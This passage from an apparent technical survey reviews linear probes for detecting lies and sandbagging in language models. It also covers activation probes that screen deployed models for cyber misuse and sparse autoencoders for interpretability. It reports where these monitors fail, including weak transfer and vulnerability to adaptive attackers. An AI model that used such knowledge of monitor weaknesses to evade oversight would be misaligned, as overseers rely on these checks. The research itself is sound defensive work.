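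Instruction pairs have a related problem, because the training label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. In one of Jayabahu's controls, the replies didn't mention the bit, so they contained no lie, yet probes could still tell the two instructions apart from those replies. This fits the weak results on lies told without instructions.

### Attempts to make probes transfer

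*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes and finds that they differ most in their training data. Other researchers have tried changing the data, limiting which directions a probe can use, or replacing the trained probe with a direction found another way. The table shows some of the results.

| Change | Model | Test data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
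| One better prompt pair | Gemma-2-9B | Ten deception datasets | 0.689 | 0.721 |
| Best prompt pair for each dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Ten deception datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |
| Selected components | Llama-3.1-8B | Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 |
| Selected components | Llama-3.1-8B | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Persona direction | Llama-3.3-70B | Datasets other than the training one | 0.732 | 0.916 |
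| Persona direction | Qwen2.5-72B | Datasets other than the training one | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Training on the model's own replies | Llama-3.3-70B | Five Liars' Bench datasets | 0.778 | 0.878 |

The prompt results come from Natarajan and colleagues, who wrote prompts for different kinds of deception, such as concealment and lying under pressure. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation across about 2,000 probes, far more than anything else they varied; the choice of layer explained 2.7%. But they picked the best pair for each dataset using the test results, so the score of 0.797 is an upper limit. To reach it, someone deploying a probe would need to know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

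Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, limited the directions that a probe could use. They trained on role-playing scenarios and extracted the 100 principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most. They then had a language model rate how likely each component was to carry over to other settings, based on the examples that scored highest and lowest on it. Training a probe on the 19 top-rated components produced the gains in the table. When they instead chose components using labeled test data, AUROC reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, so better subsets exist than the one chosen from the language model's ratings.

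Al Zami and colleagues computed persona directions without using labeled lies. They had each model play deceptive and honest roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. They started with an earlier set of roles and added some that deny knowledge. On Llama, Mistral and Gemma, these directions transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. On Qwen they transferred worse, even after the researchers got Qwen to stay in character more often.

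Llama's large gain also depends on what the persona direction is compared with. Without the dataset of knowledge denials, a probe trained on all the other datasets together did almost as well as the persona direction (0.915 against 0.917). With a threshold that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the persona direction caught 47% of the lies. It would have placed 11th of 30 in an outside lie-detection competition, while an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs would have placed fifth.

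The evidence on training data is mixed. In the Llama experiments, training on several kinds of lies at once raised average AUROC from 0.732 to 0.850, and training on Llama's own honest and dishonest replies also helped. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that a more varied set of training prompts slightly lowered median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and honest replies), from 0.84 to 0.81. Al Zami and colleagues found that more varied role-play questions didn't help persona directions either.

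### Probes in deployed products

Companies already use probes to detect misuse, a task for which they can get many labeled examples. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. The probes needed almost no extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems that screen conversations with a probe first and send some of them to a classifier that uses more compute, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

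The most detailed account of such a system is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used short prompts for training, but their tests included prompts of around 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere inside.

An ordinary linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result. If 900,000 harmless tokens score −1 each and 100 harmful ones score 5, the average is about −0.999. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A window inside the harmful passage would still score 5.

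Taking a maximum can also cause more false alarms, because each additional window is another chance for one. A linear probe that used the maximum of a moving average missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. The table lists error rates in percent for three other probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the prompts itself. An attention probe averages over the whole prompt but learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

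| Error | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41 | 10.07 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 9.98 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13 | 87.88 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
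| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32 | 35.91 | 26.25 | 13.51 |

The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a weighted average that penalizes false alarms on ordinary prompts most. But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the remaining 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts had an error of 2.38%, but training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive.

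The selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts, which suggests that it responds partly to the topic. Flash seems to do the same. Neither method is reliable against attackers who adapt their requests to get past it.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on far more data. The probe reads one layer of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, and carries information from one token to the next. The researchers split long sessions into individual requests, actions and explanations, and trained the probe on over a million of these passages, which a language model had labeled. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions. Kimi K3, a language model reading the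 text, caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 users.

The probe did not keep this advantage on all data. It raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3, though the probe checked every token while Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole. Kimi K3 and two other language models also did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates on isolated requests, which were unlike the long sessions in the training data.

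Alfano and colleagues also tested the effect of less specific training labels. They trained matching probes with either one label per passage or one label for the whole session, and measured AUROC over false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. The probe trained on passage labels was much better at picking out harmful requests, scoring 0.900 against 0.641. The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947.

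Even with passage labels, the main probe flagged 21% of the harmless passages in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. The probe may still be responding partly to the surrounding conversation. But when Alfano and colleagues read the flagged passages, many appeared harmful, so some may have been mislabeled.

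## Splitting activations into sparse features

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has already thought of. Sparse dictionary learning instead starts from the activations alone. It searches for a long list of directions, called a dictionary, so that each activation vector can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

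### From photographs to sparse autoencoders

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 1993, when Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang described signals using dictionaries with more entries than the signals had dimensions. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the dictionary itself from unlabeled photographs of natural scenes. Many of its entries were edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

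The same mathematics fits superposition, in which each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown directions. Splitting the vectors up this way requires finding both the directions and the amount of each one in every vector. There are more amounts to find than numbers in the vector, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity*, but recovering them is possible because most are zero. Even then, finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

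The usual shortcut is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a wide, mostly inactive layer. Each unit in that layer is called a latent. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

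Here x is the activation vector from the language model, x̂ is the reconstruction and m is the number of latents, usually many times the number of entries in x. For latent i, eᵢ is a vector of encoder weights, cᵢ is a bias, fᵢ is the activation strength and dᵢ is the direction, a vector of length 1. All latents share the offset b, which is subtracted at the start and added back at the end.

Training adjusts all of these except x and m to minimize

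L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

averaged over a large number of activations, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Fixing the length of each dᵢ closes a loophole: otherwise training could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

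### An example with three directions

The three color directions from the discussion of superposition make a small dictionary:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose an SAE has learned these directions, uses the same vectors as its encoder weights, and has no biases or offset. For the input x = 2d₁, the ReLU sets the two negative dot products to zero, and the encoder correctly returns (2, 0, 0).

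Now let x = 2d₁ + d₂, which is about (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the encoder returns (1.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75, although latent values of (2, 1, 0) would reconstruct x exactly. The second latent is 0 because d₂ contributes 1 to its dot product and 2d₁ contributes −1.

The example also shows why the method needs sparsity. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the reconstruction. The codes (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (12, 11, 10) all rebuild x perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction loss. The penalty is 3λ for the first code, 6λ for the second and 33λ for the third, so the first has the lowest total loss.

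Different encoder weights could fix this input, but no choice of weights and biases works for every input. The inputs 2d₁ + d₂ and 2d₁ + d₃ add up to 3d₁, and so do the inputs 2d₁ and d₁. Any weighted sum plus a bias must therefore have the same total over each pair. But the correct strengths of d₁ total 4 for the first pair (2 and 2) and 3 for the second (2 and 1), so a single step of weighted sums followed by a ReLU can't get all four right.

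A method that takes several steps can recover how much of each direction an activation contains. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang proposed in 1993, picks the direction with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that component, and repeats the process on the remainder. Suppose x = 2d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors with a dot product of −0.5. Matching pursuit first takes 1.5 of d₁, then 0.75 of d₂, then another 0.375 of d₁, and the totals approach 2 and 1.

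Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic dictionary methods but chose the one-step encoder because it takes little enough compute to train on billions of activations, and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself couldn't access. The encoder computes weighted sums followed by an activation function, as an MLP layer does, so an SAE should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

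In the experiments of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), methods that solved for each input separately did nearly as well on new data as on familiar data, while SAEs had a large and persistent gap between the two. But one of the slower methods took up to 6,000 seconds as the number of latents grew. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that even a more accurate solution doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the intended features.

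### What the variants repair

The L1 penalty depends on how strong the active latents are as well as how many there are, so it reduces their strengths. For the input 2d₁, an SAE that uses only the first latent has a loss of (2 − f₁)² + λf₁. The loss is lowest at f₁ = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the latent's strength is 1.8 instead of the 2 that would reconstruct the input exactly. Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for this shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the original ones.

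TopK drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This removes the shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ to reach it.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a learned threshold θ instead. If z is the weighted sum that the encoder computes, then

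JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose z is 2 when a feature is present, but interference from other features can push it to 0.4 when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU would then output 0.4 for the absent feature. Lowering the bias by 0.5 changes that output to 0 but also reduces the 2 to 1.5, while a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.4 to 0 and keeps the 2 unchanged.

JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents regardless of their strength. Because a count changes in jumps, its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't show which way to move the threshold θ during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimated the slope from activations in a narrow window around θ. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

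Some tokens need more latents than others, so using the same k for every token is inefficient. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping an average of k latents per token. Suppose k is 2, one token's activations are 5, 4 and 3, and another's are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 1 and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1. After training, a single threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in its batch.

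The number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on Gemma, but a more accurate reconstruction doesn't always preserve the model's behavior better. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, BatchTopK gave better word predictions than JumpReLU only at the smallest k they tried.

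Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption, a side effect of training for sparsity. Suppose the activation for a comma is p + q, where p is a direction for punctuation in general and q is one for commas in particular. Separate latents for p and q would both have to be active to represent the comma, whereas a single latent with a direction along p + q can represent it alone. Training for sparsity favors the single latent, so the punctuation latent does not activate on commas, which makes its label misleading.

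A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in order and adds up a reconstruction loss for several nested groups:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂₍ⱼ₎‖², for j = m₁, m₂, …, m

where x̂₍ⱼ₎ uses only the first j latents. The early latents must rebuild commas without help from the later ones, so they tend to stay general. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE's general latent went silent whenever a more specific one was active, and the nested version avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that absorption also fell substantially on Gemma 2 2B, though the nesting doesn't fully solve the problem.

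*Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) criticized the encoder's use of the dot product, which grows with the length of the activation vector. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, so length has little effect on what the model does next, but a latent can still be among the top k just because the vector is long. The paper instead scored latents mainly by the angle between the vector and the encoder weights. On Qwen3-8B, with equally good reconstruction, the best single latent for a labeled concept averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 67% for the standard encoder, though the standard encoder did better on sentiment.

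### The first dictionaries for language models

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the layer's activations, and examined the one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activations correlated most with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activations correlated with those of the first latent at 0.91, so the latent was not specific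 to one training run.

Larger dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One with 4,096 had three, and larger dictionaries had more. One dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be some ideal set of features that smaller dictionaries summarize, but on this evidence the number of features depends at least partly on dictionary size.

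In the same year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to models with several layers, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In the main comparison, the dictionaries had twice as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions. One latent was active only on apostrophes, and removing it from the residual stream mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". In early layers, the latents were easier to describe than directions from standard statistical methods, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

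### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

It was unclear whether the method would work on much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (online May 2024, published as a paper May 2026) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

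The best-known latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent's activation at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction clearly influences the output in a way that fits its label, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

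Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelled word in an English sentence. Raising its activation on correct code made the model produce an error message. Lowering it far below zero on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the mistake. These tests are more convincing than the label alone, because they changed the latent in contexts that were not used to name it.

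However, many latents were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had 34 million latents.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination of others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" could together identify New York City.

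Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens. To reduce the number of dead latents, they initialized each latent's encoder weights to match its decoder direction and added a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these measures.

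They then replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions and let the rest of the model run. Its predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Earlier studies had used a scale on which setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them alone scores 100%. The same SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, but even a poor reconstruction scores well because setting the whole residual stream to zero does so much damage.

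Bricken and colleagues had used the same kind of scale for their one-layer model, and their dictionary of 4,096 latents scored 79%. They removed only the MLP layer's contribution, so their score isn't comparable with either GPT-4 figure. The compute measure is easier to interpret, and by that measure a dictionary of 16 million latents left out much of what GPT-4 uses. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

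### Open dictionaries

Most researchers can't train SAEs on this scale, so they rely on dictionaries that others have released. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope (2024) as the first large open collection. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Alibaba models, some of them mixture-of-experts models. The table compares some of the dictionaries.

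| Source | Language model | Activations | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1 million to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, one late layer | 16 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models | Residual stream, every layer | 32,768 to 131,072 |
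| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs, every layer | About 16,000 or 65,000 |

The widest dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* has less than a hundredth as many latents as GPT-4's, but the collection lets researchers follow features from layer to layer. Adding latents usually improves reconstruction. For layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a dictionary of about 16,000 latents left 18.6% of the variance unexplained with 76 active per token, while one of about 64,000 left 15.0% with 61 active. But He and colleagues found that for attention outputs, their larger dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently than their smaller ones.

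### How latents get their names

After training, each latent has only a number, such as 31164353 for the Golden Gate Bridge. The simplest way to name a latent is to collect the passages where it is most active and look for what they have in common. This can mislead, because weak activations may follow a different pattern. For example, when the Arabic latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script.

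People can't read the examples for millions of latents, so language models write most of the descriptions. The standard method comes from a 2023 OpenAI project that described neurons. A language model receives passages marked with a latent's activations and writes a short description. Then a language model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts how active the latent is on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

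Cunningham and colleagues listed descriptions of the first five latents in one dictionary, with scores for how well each description predicted its latent's activations. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance.

If the test passages include only the strongest activations and random text, a description just has to separate strong activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled passages across the whole range of activation strengths. Claude's descriptions predicted the activations of latents much better than those of neurons. A human annotator also found latents easier to interpret. On a scale of how clear and consistent the meaning was, the median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the annotator couldn't guess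 what it represented.

They also tested whether the descriptions could predict each latent's effect on the output. Claude read a description and judged whether the latent would make a given token more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a useful check because the descriptions were based only on the inputs.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each passage fit a latent's description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others, nearly all passages with strong activations fit the description, and those with weak activations fit less well. But the researchers had picked these latents because their meanings were straightforward. The ratings also measure only whether the concept is present when the latent is active, not whether the latent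 is active whenever the concept is present, which the researchers found harder to test.

A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" got a high score under the standard method. Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 100 of them after "don't" or "can't". The description has 100% recall because it covers every case in which the latent is active, but only 10% precision because the latent is active in just 100 of the 1,000 cases it covers. Random test passages rarely contain "stop", so they rarely reveal the mistake. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

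Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing descriptions of latents on close alternatives, such as text that contains "stop" but not "don't", and checking whether the same description fits other latents equally well. Naihin and Stambler used a less demanding test. They had one language model describe 1,000 latents from each of three dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, and had another judge whether the descriptions predicted when the latents were active. Only 19% to 21% of the latents counted as interpretable.

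## Testing sparse dictionaries against simple alternatives

A latent can have a convincing description without being a unit that the network uses. Checking this directly would require a list of the network's true features, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers have instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, trained SAEs on networks with random weights, fixed parts of the SAEs at random values, and trained SAEs more than once to see whether the same latents appear each time.

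### Probing with latents

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on only a few of them should need less data than a probe trained on the raw activations, and irrelevant patterns should mislead it less. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Google's Gemma Scope SAEs to convert Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token into latents. They then kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

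They chose probes as someone would in real use, without looking at the test data. For each task, they selected the method with the best validation score and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. With randomly flipped labels, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression, and it often did worse on test data that differed from the training data.

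One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French translations of them. It was active on the English phrase but completely inactive on the French one, and nothing in its description suggested this would happen.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the comparison also included an attention probe, which can combine information from the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

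Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safeguards. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

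One possible explanation is that the SAEs missed the relevant concepts. Another is that "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that a linear probe can combine but a few latents can't. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used SAE latents to remove bias from a classifier, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. In his view, even a perfect decomposition might not produce sparse probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

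Another DeepMind result avoids this objection because it doesn't involve sparse probes. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on the new data. The SAE had therefore discarded some information that the probe needed.

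### Steering with latents

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of doing this on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from existing descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write 144 training examples per concept. Each method had to detect the concept in new text and make the model include it in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on the concept (c), on following the instruction (i) and on fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

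score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

One steered model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. The response got 2 for the concept of alcohol, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

The table shows average results. For prompting, a language model judges in the detection test whether the concept is present, and in the steering test it writes an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights.

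| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with that description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

Using labeled examples to find latents greatly improved concept detection, though the latents found this way were hardly better than counting words. It did not improve steering. The linear probe was also among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer.

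Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labels written by people instead. They collected posts from Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, they got scores close to AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but below prompting. The same procedure didn't work well on Llama-3.1-8B.

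The two studies also used different layers and different SAEs, and AxBench added a multiple of the latent's direction, while the reply set the latent to a fixed activation. But these differences probably don't explain the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, and using sparser SAEs made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also list steering strength as a difference, saying that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

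AxBench and the reply differ mainly in how they chose concepts. AxBench tested each method on every concept in a fixed list, while the reply kept only concepts for which it had found a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags, possibly because they are simpler. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, but its score comes from the AxBench concepts. The reply shows that some well-chosen latents steer effectively, but not that SAEs are a good choice for someone who starts with a particular concept in mind.

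Simpler directions also did better in a later benchmark on steering Llama-3.1-8B toward a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. But the best settings used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Even an untrained network's activations can produce latents that seem meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes with randomized weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on the real models, and automatic descriptions of their latents scored about as highly. One possible reason is that a random transformer still starts with a separate vector for each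 token and carries it through the residual stream. A latent that responds to a single word would then be easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions could move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. With a restricted BatchTopK SAE, descriptions of latents predicted whether they would be active on a passage with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ordinary one and 50% for guessing. A restricted JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with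 85% for an ordinary one.

But this control is less random than it sounds. Let r be the starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. Then

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent could therefore learn a lot about a real feature without breaking the rule.

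Fixing the decoder directions completely is a stricter control, and ordinary SAEs were clearly better than these fixed versions on some measures. The fixed JumpReLU version explained only 58% of the variance. Another test used the SAEs to edit facts, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. Ordinary BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, and versions with a fixed decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62.

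On a third measure, identifying a labeled concept from a single latent, the versions with fixed and trained decoders were both 70% accurate. A version with fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine what each latent responds to, still reached 65%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since some of the 73,728 will match a concept by chance. High scores for descriptions or single-latent probes are therefore weak evidence unless they clearly beat a random control.

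Averaging description scores across latents can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents respond to particular pairs of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction. The average score would be high because the word-pair latents are easy to describe and outnumber the others, yet the descriptions would explain almost nothing about a typical activation. The researchers recommend weighting each latent's score by how often that latent is active.

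Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each activation vector had 100 entries and combined, on average, 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were up to 20,000 times as common as others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

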